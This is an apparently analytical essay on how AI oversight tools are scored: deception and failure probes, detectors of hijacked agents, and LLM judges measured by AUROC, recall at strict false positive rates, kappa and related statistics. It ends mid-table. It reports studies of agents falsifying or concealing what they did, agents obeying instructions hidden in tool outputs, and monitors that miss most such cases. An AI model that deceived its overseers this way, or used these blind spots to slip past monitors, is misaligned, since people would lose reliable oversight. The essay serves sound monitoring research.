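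A simple inequality shows how little AUROC guarantees. Take a threshold with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. Every missed positive scores below the threshold and every false alarm scores above it, so each pairing of a missed positive with a false alarm is in the wrong order. The share of such pairs can't exceed the share of all pairs that the probe misorders:

$$(1-r)\,f \le 1-\text{AUROC}$$

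A probe can have an AUROC of 0.98 and still catch no positives at a 1% false positive rate. Guaranteeing that it catches half the positives at that rate requires an AUROC of at least 0.995. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the same guarantee requires at least 0.9995. Real probes usually do better than this worst case, but we can't tell how much better from the AUROC alone.

### How many alarms are real

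Operators need low false positive rates because what they are looking for is rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) evaluates a detector of silent failures, in which an AI agent leaves a task unfinished without producing an error. The agents served airline and retail customers, and the final state of the database determined whether a run had succeeded. The detector measures how far a run's activations and text are from those of successful runs, and checks for tool errors. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught 63.2% of failures.

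If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, the precision of the alarm is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 316 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 32 | 95 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 0.06 |

A stricter threshold raises precision, but most alarms are still false. At a 5% false positive rate, recall is 57.6%, and precision is 0.38 when 5% of runs fail and 0.10 when 1% do. For half the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.6%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs to review first, and setting the threshold by how many alerts people can handle.

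The low precisions are calculated rather than observed. In the test data, 144 of 165 runs failed, so precision was 0.978. The calculation uses a false positive rate of about 10%, which comes from two false alarms among only 21 successful runs, the same runs used to set the threshold. If the false positive rate on new runs were 20%, precision at a 1% failure rate would be 0.03 instead of 0.06.

The false positive rate also depends on which negatives the researchers include. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, run at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task) contain an attack, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. In that calculation, 27% of the negatives are hard ones, which the detector flags more often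 than ordinary harmless trajectories. Precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary negatives and 0.039 with only hard ones, so two papers could assume the same attack rate and still report precisions that differ threefold for the same detector.

### Deception probes

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, like returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, and added pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. It labelled a trajectory as falsification if the agent explicitly claimed something that the record contradicted, such as deletions that never happened.

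The researchers replayed the trajectories through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probes therefore read the internal state of a model that was processing the transcript, not of the agent that wrote it. One probe looked for falsification. A combined detector also used probes for concealment and evasive wording, and raised an alarm if any of the three did. These are the results on trajectories from Gemini models:

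| Target | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe resembles Probe P. Most of the false reports score slightly lower than a few honest turns, so a slightly looser threshold catches many more false reports. The probe caught 7, 21 and 37 of the 37 positive trajectories at the three thresholds. Because there were so few positives, the 95% interval for recall is wide, at roughly 10% to 34% for the strictest threshold and 41% to 71% for the middle one. Even 34% is far below what most readers would expect from an AUROC of 0.979.

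Zhang and colleagues measured recall per trajectory but false positives per turn, and the trajectories in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. An honest trajectory therefore has many chances to set off the alarm, so the share of honest trajectories flagged could be higher than 1% or 2%. If the AUROC compares whole trajectories, as the reported counts suggest, the inequality above implies that the probe flagged at most 4.9% of honest trajectories at the threshold with 56.8% recall.

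Other deception probes have done well on both measures in some settings. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Each true statement in the training data appeared twice as the model's own truncated reply, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be deceptive. On a role-playing test, in which characters have a reason to lie, the probe had an AUROC of 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the training design on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their best probe on the same test had an AUROC of 0.706 and caught only 7.8% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. They suspect that model size explains the difference, though they did not test a larger model. Recall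 at strict thresholds evidently varies between deception probes, so it needs to be measured for each one.

### Thresholds chosen in advance

Researchers often report recall at the threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives on the test set, but an operator has to choose the threshold beforehand, using other data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) imitated this by fixing each threshold on a separate set of negatives, with 95% confidence that the false positive rate would stay below a target. It then ran the monitor once on the test set.

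The table covers three of Gao's tests. In the first, the monitor looks for high-stakes requests. In the second, it predicts whether a model will refuse. In the third, it predicts whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The first two monitors combine activations with text, and the third uses activations alone.

| Test | AUROC | Target FPR | Actual FPR | Recall |
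|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 5% | 0.7% | 64% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 10% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 5% | 2.4% | 72% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 10% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden instructions | 0.803 | 10% | 18.7% | 53% |

The monitor in the first row ran at a false positive rate of 0.7%, not 5%, so the row is a less clear case of a high AUROC hiding poor recall than it looks. Gao had only 69 negatives for setting the threshold, and with so few, only a very strict threshold could meet the confidence requirement. More negatives would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher recall. The shortage of data and the weakness of the monitor both contribute to the 64%, and this test can't separate them.

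The hidden-instructions monitor had the opposite problem. Its target false positive rate was 10%, but it flagged 14 of 75 negative cases. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases. AUROC can't reveal this failure because it doesn't involve a threshold. Neither can recall measured at a threshold chosen on the test set.

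Another monitor in the same test, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. These two results are not quite comparable. The AUROC is based on single attempts, while each case in the recall figure consists of up to ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the case. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one. Keeping the false alarm rate per case below 5% therefore requires a much stricter threshold than it would for single attempts.

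### How many negatives a 1% rate requires

The strictest threshold that a set of negatives can support is its highest score. Suppose the true false positive rate at some threshold is above 1%. The chance that $m$ independent negatives all score at or below it is then less than $0.99^m$. To be 95% confident that this has not happened, a researcher needs $0.99^m \le 0.05$. For a target rate $\alpha$ and an accepted risk of error $\delta$, Gao gives the general form:

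$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, this requires 59 negatives for a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In a fourth test, on agents using customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent negatives, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% rate. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but the procedure could not set any threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because reporting "0% false positives" would have made it look like a success.

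These minimums allow a researcher to set a threshold, but measuring the false positive rate with any precision takes far more data. If exactly 1% of the negatives set off the alarm, the 95% intervals are as follows:

| Negatives | False alarms | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Bajwa and Poesio leave out recall at 1% when a test set has fewer than 100 negatives, which is a sensible but lenient rule. With 100 negatives, one or two unusual examples determine the threshold, and one positive mislabelled as negative could change it completely. The negatives also have to be independent. A thousand turns from twenty conversations provide much less information than a thousand separate conversations, because turns within a conversation resemble each other.

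### Do the two metrics rank probes differently?

These examples show that a probe can have high AUROC and low recall, but a ranking reverses only when two probes swap places under a different metric. Bajwa and Poesio provide the most detailed comparison, using five probes built by two methods. Difference-of-means probes use the direction from the average activation on negative examples to the average on positive examples, while logistic regression learns a boundary between the two classes. The probes read either the last token or all tokens, and one learned which tokens to weight most. Bajwa and Poesio trained the probes on invented situations, then tested how well they detected high-stakes topics in 2,984 real conversations.

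| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Difference of means, all tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.687 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% |

The third probe has a clearly higher AUROC than the fifth, with 95% intervals of 0.72 to 0.75 and 0.67 to 0.70, but the fifth has more than twice the recall. Bajwa and Poesio give no intervals for recall. With about 1,500 positives, though, the gap of 3.2 percentage points is several times larger than sampling error in the positives would explain. The thresholds add some noise because each depends on about 15 negatives, but this is still fairly good evidence of a reversal. The first two probes also change places, though this reversal is less certain because their AUROC intervals overlap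 and the gap in recall is smaller.

Neither one seems to matter much in practice, because an operator who needed a 1% false positive rate would reject all five probes. At that rate, none catches more than 7.3% of positives, compared with 1% for random scoring.

Elsewhere in the same study, the metrics agreed much better on how the probes ranked, but not on how far apart they were. On new examples of the invented situations, both metrics put all five probes in the same order, but two probes with nearly equal AUROCs (0.968 and 0.962) had recalls of 68% and 40%. The metrics also agreed on the best probe for deception in the role-playing test and for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in arithmetic questions. In the arithmetic test, the best probe led the runner-up by only 0.018 on AUROC but caught 20% of positives, compared with the runner-up's 5%.

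Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails and either 1,750 legitimate emails or an equally small number. When they tested the probes on text messages, the larger set of legitimate emails raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. Someone would therefore train with the extra legitimate emails only if they chose the method by AUROC rather than by recall.

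This is too weak to count as a reversal. Both changes are small and averaged over five probes, the text gives no uncertainty interval for either, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the result inconclusive. They also picked the five probes with the highest AUROC, which may favour that metric. The two metrics did not move in opposite directions in any of their five other comparisons, which used different data or more positives. On new emails, for instance, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 and recall by 0.093.

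Gao produced a clearer case by training one version of the refusal monitor to optimise only the part of the curve with false positive rates up to 10%, instead of the whole AUROC. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and presents it as exploratory. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so optimising the low end of the curve doesn't reliably help.

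Accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a language model reason before giving a verdict makes it more accurate at detecting unsafe content and hallucinations, but can lower its recall at very low false positive rates. An operator who compared the two modes only on accuracy might turn reasoning on and catch fewer cases at those rates.

### When AUROC is the better choice

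Many researchers train probes to learn whether a model's activations contain information about, say, lying, rather than to build an alarm. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses AUROC as its main metric for this reason, and leaves strict false positive rates to later work on deployment. If lies tend to score higher than truthful answers, the activations contain information about lying, even if the highest-scoring few percent include too many truthful answers for the probe to work as an alarm.

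Their results include a case where recall alone would have wrongly suggested that a probe had found nothing. The probe was trained on ordinary lies and tested on models that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. At its default threshold, it caught 1% of these denials. But its AUROC was 0.14, far below the 0.5 of random scoring, so it was quite consistently giving truthful answers higher deception scores than lies. Reversing the sign of its scores would give an AUROC of 0.86. The activations distinguished the two kinds of answer, but in the opposite direction from the training data.

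In another test by Moustafa and colleagues, a probe had a recall of 1.00 and an AUROC of 0.54. With a ranking that poor, the probe must also have flagged at least 45% of the truthful answers to catch every lie. Recall is informative only alongside a false positive rate, and they calculated recall at a default threshold that let the false positive rate vary from probe to probe.

AUROC also makes better use of small datasets, because it compares every positive example with every negative one. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests has only 27 honest examples. That is far too few to estimate recall at a 1% false positive rate, but enough to put the AUROC of their best probe between 0.97 and 1.00.

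Two other common arguments for AUROC are weaker. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for mistaken tool calls, prefers AUROC for comparing models with different error rates because class balance doesn't affect it, but the same is true of recall at a fixed false positive rate. Bajwa and Poesio argue that no single threshold is comparable across probes whose scores are on different scales. That is a good objection to accuracy at a shared threshold, but it doesn't apply to recall at a 1% false positive rate, because the threshold is set separately for each probe.

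An AUROC needs a baseline even when the question is what a model represents. Researchers use control tasks to check for memorisation, but they can also compare the probe with a simple rule that ignores the activations. On a larger set of 660 runs, Naagarajan and Streif's activation score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.787, while counting the steps in each run gave 0.716. After they adjusted the activation score for transcript length, its AUROC fell to 0.679.

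## The same judge verdicts scored in different ways

A judge's verdicts on a benchmark are fixed, so researchers can rescore them with another formula and see whether the judges' ranking changes. Norman and colleagues published raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks. Some judges do swap order between the two metrics, but rescoring can change which verdicts are counted as well as the formula, and much of the apparent effect of kappa seems to come from how ties are treated.

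### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

The 21 judges came from nine providers, and Norman and colleagues ran them in March and April 2026 with built-in reasoning switched off or limited. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

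They call the drop from raw agreement to kappa "kappa deflation". It averaged 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. On MT-Bench the drop varied by judge, so some judges ranked differently by kappa than by raw agreement.

| Judge on MT-Bench | Raw agreement | Rank | Kappa | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 1 | 0.484 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 2 | 0.511 | 1 |
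| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 6 | 0.440 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 8 | 0.457 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 | 14 | 0.451 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 15 | 0.447 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 fell furthest, from sixth on raw agreement to thirteenth on kappa. But the judges in the middle of the table are so close together that a drop of seven places means little. Sonnet 4 leads GPT-4.1 by 1.3 points on raw agreement and trails it by 1.1 points on kappa. The nine judges ranked seventh to fifteenth on kappa are within 2.2 points of each other. With 2,391 comparisons, the 95% interval for a single judge is at least 1.5 points either side for raw agreement and about 3 points either side for kappa. Differences between judges are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, since all the judges saw the same comparisons. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the comparisons are not independent,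 which reduces precision.

Norman and colleagues give no intervals because, they argue, their figures describe the whole benchmark and are not estimates from a sample. That is enough to describe the results on these 2,391 comparisons. But someone choosing a judge for new material needs to know whether the ranking would hold up, and for most of these pairs of judges the figures can't show that it would. Changing the benchmark had a larger effect than changing the metric. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by kappa and twentieth on JudgeBench.

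### How much of the gap comes from ties

Suppose people preferred the first and second answers equally often and never called a tie. Chance agreement would then be 0.5 regardless of how often the judge picked each answer, and kappa would be $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.70, a drop of 15 points. The reported kappa is 0.511, a drop of 34 points, so chance correction on the same comparisons would explain less than half of the gap.

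Ties probably explain most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, a convention from the 2023 MT-Bench paper. Kappa apparently includes them, since Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench as having three labels and put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of 0.67. Including ties would then account for about 17 points of the gap, and correcting for chance would account for about 16.

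This split is only a reconstruction, because the paper does not report how often people and judges called ties. If people called ties on 15% of comparisons and the judge never did, ties would account for 13 points and chance correction for 21. Either way, the headline figure combines the effects of ties and chance correction, and "kappa deflation" describes only the second.

The 2023 results fit this explanation. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time when ties counted and 85% without ties. Corrected for chance, these figures become 0.49 and 0.70, almost the same as Gemini's reported kappa and the kappa it would have without ties. A reader who had used the 2023 figure with ties would have expected a kappa of around 0.5.

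Ties may also explain the changes in order. With two equally common labels, kappa equals $2p_o - 1$, which always ranks judges as raw agreement does. Sonnet 4's change in rank must therefore come from either the ties or an imbalance between first and second answers in the human labels.

The top two judges on JudgeBench show the effect of unresolved verdicts more clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 on raw agreement, 0.964 to 0.956, but trails it on kappa, 0.841 to 0.875. Gemini's raw agreement must leave out some of the 350 pairs, because 337 correct verdicts out of 350 would give 0.963 and 338 would give 0.966. The published figures fit well if Gemini got 321 of 333 pairs right, Opus got 328 of 343 right, and the kappa calculation counted the missing 17 and 7 pairs as errors. The missing pairs could be ties or unusable answers.

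On that reading, Opus found more of the correct answers, and Gemini was more often right when it chose an answer. The two scores do favor different judges, but chance correction did not cause the reversal. The reversal also depends on a difference of seven correct answers, which is too small to establish that Opus is better.

Leaving out a judge's ties can hide much larger differences than this. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of correct answers. In each pair, one answer gave a complete chain of evidence, and the other added citations but left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The researchers then gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citation style. GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer every time with the mildest instructions, but in only 2% of comparisons with the strictest, when it called nearly all the rest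 ties. It almost never picked the worse answer, so agreement calculated without ties would be close to 100% in both cases.

The strictest instructions were a stress test, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 already called ties on 28.5% of comparisons under the next-strictest instructions. Counting every tie as an error would be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues point out that a tie is correct when two answers differ only in presentation, and may be reasonable when people can't choose between them either. Whether a tie should count against the judge depends on the pair, and can't be determined from raw agreement or kappa.

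### Balanced labels lower chance agreement

Norman and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the gap is largest on MT-Bench. They write that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance, and that the gap shrinks on the other benchmarks because their labels are less balanced. The formula implies the opposite. Subtracting kappa from raw agreement gives

$$p_o - \kappa = (1-p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}$$

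so the gap grows with chance agreement, and chance agreement is lowest when the labels are equally common. This is what happens to a raw agreement of 0.849 if judge and people use the labels equally often:

| Label frequencies | Chance agreement | Kappa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, one third each | 0.33 | 0.77 | 8 |
| Two labels, 50% each | 0.50 | 0.70 | 15 |
| Two labels, 90% and 10% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 69 |

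A balanced set of three labels should therefore have produced the smallest gap. Norman and colleagues also write that agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 with a chance level of one third corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but the formula gives 0.70 to 0.77. Their numbers are consistent only if the agreement figure is lower, such as one that includes ties.

The gap is small on RewardBench mainly because the judges did well there. Their average raw agreement was 0.91. With two balanced labels, the gap equals $1 - p_o$, or 9 points, which is close to the reported average of 10.

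### When every correct answer is in the same position

RewardBench's labels are balanced only because Norman and colleagues changed how they presented the pairs. The standard loader for testing judges puts every chosen response in position A, so the correct label is always "A". If a judge answers "A" on a share $a$ of the pairs, its raw agreement and its agreement expected by chance are both $a$. Kappa is therefore zero whether the judge is right 95% or 60% of the time.

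Raw agreement also fails here, though less obviously than kappa. A judge that ignored the responses and always chose the first would score 100%. No formula applied to these verdicts could separate skill from a preference for position A, but kappa's zeros at least make the problem visible.

After the researchers assigned the positions at random, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. They report that this refuted their prediction that it would stay below 0.05. The judges saw the pairs in a new arrangement, so the improvement comes from better test data rather than from rescoring the same verdicts.

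Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, describe a similar problem with pairs of good and bad designs. Randomising the sides reduced the position skew from 0.916 to almost exactly 0.5. If 0.916 is the share of pairs in which the better design was on a particular side, a judge that always chose that side would have reached 92% agreement before randomisation.

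A judge can also give consistent verdicts and still be poor because it favors one position. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for agreement between repeated runs, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992. When they showed it each pair in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, against 50% for an unbiased judge. Despite its consistency, its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest of the 21 judges.

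### Agreement on skewed safety data

Safety verdicts are often nearly all the same, so the choice between raw and chance-corrected agreement matters more. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues report both in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). They took 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, had GPT-4o-mini answer them, and translated the answers into five languages. Six judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on each version. A consistent judge should give the same verdict in every language.

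| Judge, on whether the response is safe | Matching verdicts across languages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks last on matching verdicts and first on alpha. It called most responses unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice, but it also passed some. Its verdicts therefore had many chances to change between languages, but it repeated its distinctions more often than chance would, which raises its alpha. GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same label in every language, so it was perfectly stable, but this does not show whether it could recognise an unsafe response.

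Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high raw agreement with low alpha reflects a dominant label rather than reliable judging. This is a good argument against choosing GPT-4o-mini based on the first column. It doesn't show that Haiku is the better judge, because the study has no human labels to rule out the possibility that all the responses were safe and GPT-4o-mini was right every time.

Alpha can also depend on a single verdict. Command-A agreed with itself 99.89% of the time on whether the response was a refusal, but its alpha was 0.00. One odd verdict among 1,800 (300 responses in six languages) would produce exactly these figures. If that verdict had matched the rest, alpha would have been undefined. A reader who saw only the alpha might conclude that the judge was guessing, although it had consistently found virtually no refusals.

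A low alpha is more informative when the same study compares the six judges with each other. In English, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04. About a quarter of verdict pairs disagreed, which is too many to come from one or two odd answers. One strict judge in a lenient group is enough to make alpha this low. If five judges called everything safe and a sixth called everything unsafe, 67% of verdict pairs would match and alpha would be −0.20. Running the judges again would not help, because they would be applying different standards.

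The two measures also give different rankings of how uniformly the judges apply each criterion. On whether a response contains enough warnings, 82% of verdicts matched and alpha was 0.13. On whether a response explains its decision, 77% matched and alpha was 0.54. A team that kept only the criterion with better agreement would keep the warnings criterion if it used percent agreement and the explanation criterion if it used alpha.

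Khandelwal also reported both measures. Zhao and colleagues used PABAK and AC1 instead, arguing that kappa drops sharply when one label dominates. Their annotators compared answers with and without citations rather than judging safety, but the labels were similarly skewed. In one set of 100 pairs chosen to be close calls, the annotators agreed on 96, and AC1 was 0.958. They agreed that the answer without citations was better in only one pair. The published coefficients are consistent with 95 agreed ties, that one pair and four disagreements, in which case kappa would be about 0.3.

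The high coefficient is reasonable support for the conclusion they draw from this set, that people mostly can't choose between the answers. It would be misleading as evidence that the annotators could reliably pick out the better answers, since only five pairs are relevant to that. In the set that supports their main claim, the annotators agreed on all 100 pairs and used more than one label, so kappa would also have been 1 and dropping it made no difference.

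### Correlation, error and pass rates

Judges that give grades allow more ways to score agreement, and the usual choice depends on the format of the grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that researchers commonly use kappa or an intraclass correlation for categories and ordered ratings, and Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for continuous scores. A study of continuous scores may therefore miss that a judge is too generous, because adding ten points to every grade does not change the correlation.

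*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of grades in several ways. Its judges marked solutions to German law exam cases out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Three people also marked each of 45 solutions, without knowing who or what had written it. People had written 30 of these, some with AI help. On those 30, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human mark, an average error of 10.8 points, and a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail.

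A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A judge that is always ten points too generous has a perfect correlation and an average error of ten, and its kappa depends on how many solutions lie just below the pass mark. On the 15 solutions written by language models, the six judges the researchers compared differed mostly in how generous they were on average (their offset). In the table, scatter is the standard deviation of the judge's error, and the last column is the root mean square error, which combines offset and scatter.

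| Judge | Average offset from human mark | Scatter | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +18.2 | 8.4 | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.4 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.9 | 13.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +16.7 | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.5 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.8 | 17.0 | 17.4 |

Gemini has the smallest scatter but ranks fifth of six on overall error because its marks are too high on average. Gemini may be the best choice for a team that can estimate this offset from some human-marked solutions and subtract it, but Opus is much better if the team has to use the marks as they are. With only 15 solutions, the order of judges with similar scatter is uncertain, but Gemini's offset is far larger than sampling error would explain.

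The offsets hardly affect the ranking of language models, but they greatly affect how many solutions pass. Each of the other judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But Opus passed 58% of the systems' solutions, while Qwen passed 88%. After Nagl and colleagues subtracted each judge's offset, the pass rates still ranged from 46% to 62%. A high rank correlation supports using any of these judges to rank systems, but not to report how many solutions pass.

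Kappa directly measures agreement on the pass decision, but it discards most of the information in a grade and so needs more data. The main judge's kappa was 0.60 on the 30 solutions written by people and 0.40 on the 15 written by language models. The 95% intervals are roughly ±0.3 and ±0.5, respectively, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Agreement between people as a ceiling

A correlation of 0.76 may sound mediocre, but the human marks are noisy too. The three marks for a solution differed by 24 points on average from lowest to highest. The intraclass correlation was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. A judge that knew each solution's true quality would still correlate only at about $\sqrt{0.84} = 0.92$ with that average. Another human reviewer, as reliable as the first three, would be expected to reach about

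$$\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.84} \approx 0.73$$

By this rough calculation, the judge tracks the average human mark about as well as one more reviewer would.

The ceiling depends on both the reviewers and the material. A single reviewer's intraclass correlation was 0.71 on solutions that people wrote unaided and 0.46 on those they wrote with AI help. If AI help makes solutions more alike in quality, the same amount of disagreement between reviewers produces a lower coefficient, and a judge's correlation would fall for the same reason. A judge's score on one kind of solution should therefore be compared with a ceiling measured on the same kind.

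Nagl and colleagues also used a more direct comparison, the alt-test. It sets aside one reviewer at a time and checks whether the judge or that reviewer comes closer to the other reviewers' marks, with a small allowance for the judge because it is cheaper. A judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of five reviewers on human solutions and none on language-model solutions, although its correlation fell only from 0.76 to 0.64.

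The second result matters more for a benchmark of language models, but it is uncertain. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of those solutions, so even a good judge could have failed. The pass is also uncertain, because the interval for the share of reviewers the judge beat runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

Human agreement is also the reference point when models judge research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's model Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

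The benchmark has 92 pairs, so 60% means about 55 correct choices, with a 95% interval of 50% to 69%. Chance performance is just inside that interval, and 92 coin tosses would land at least this far from an even split about 8% of the time. If the human estimate also comes from 92 independent choices, its interval is 68% to 85%, and the interval for the 17-point human lead is about 4 to 30 points. The data are fairly good evidence that Fable 5 did worse than the researchers and weak evidence that it did better than chance. Narrowing the model's interval to 5 points either side would take about 370 pairs.

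Correcting for chance makes Fable 5 look further behind the researchers but doesn't change their order. On a scale where a coin toss scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, Fable 5 scores 0.20 and the researchers score 0.54. Fable 5's score was 78% of the researchers' before the correction and is 37% after it.

The 77% depends on how Baig and colleagues collected the labels. Researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark uses only labels they gave with "strong" confidence. Both choices help make the reference answers clear, but people would probably agree less often on proposals they found hard to separate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. If the commenter is right, the 77% measures agreement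 on quick impressions, and agreement after a careful reading could be higher or lower.

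## Choosing a judge by the decision it serves

Developers usually use a judge to compare how often two models misbehave, publish a violation rate or block bad responses. The judge with the best score for agreement with people may not be the best one for any of these uses. If we know which decision the judge will inform, we can work out which errors harm that decision and choose a metric that counts them.

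### How a judge shrinks differences between models

Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did this for model comparisons. Suppose a share $x$ of a model's responses are violations. The judge flags some of the violations and some of the harmless responses, so the rate it reports is

$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$$

If another model's true rate is higher by $\Delta x$, its reported rate is higher by

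$$\Delta y = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x$$

Each judge therefore multiplies every true difference by its Youden's J, which is 0.614 for Judge A and 0.491 for Judge B. If one model violates the policy in 8% of its responses and another in 10%, Judge A reports about 19.4% and 20.6%, and Judge B 11.5% and 12.4%. Both judges report far too many violations, but most of the excess is the same for both models and cancels when a developer subtracts one rate from the other. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the judge with the highest J. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy because that scale is more familiar.

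The conclusion applies only to comparisons. Judge B is better for a developer who wants to publish one model's violation rate without correcting it. When the true rate is 8.3%, Judge B gives 11.6% and Judge A gives 19.6%.

Collot and colleagues reject F1 because it ignores true negatives, changes with prevalence and depends on which class is called positive. In their second pair of judges, for example, Judge C has the higher F1 when "violation" is the positive class, but Judge D has the higher F1, 0.909 to 0.902, when "no violation" is. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so it doesn't depend on which one is called positive, but it still changes with prevalence.

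### A simulated choice between judges

To test their recommendation, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had three judges, whose recall and false positive rate were random numbers between 0 and 1, and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. They used each judge to estimate the five rates from samples of responses, and measured its quality as the share of the ten pairs of models it ranked correctly. They then used each metric to choose a judge, based on a separate set of labelled examples.

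| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
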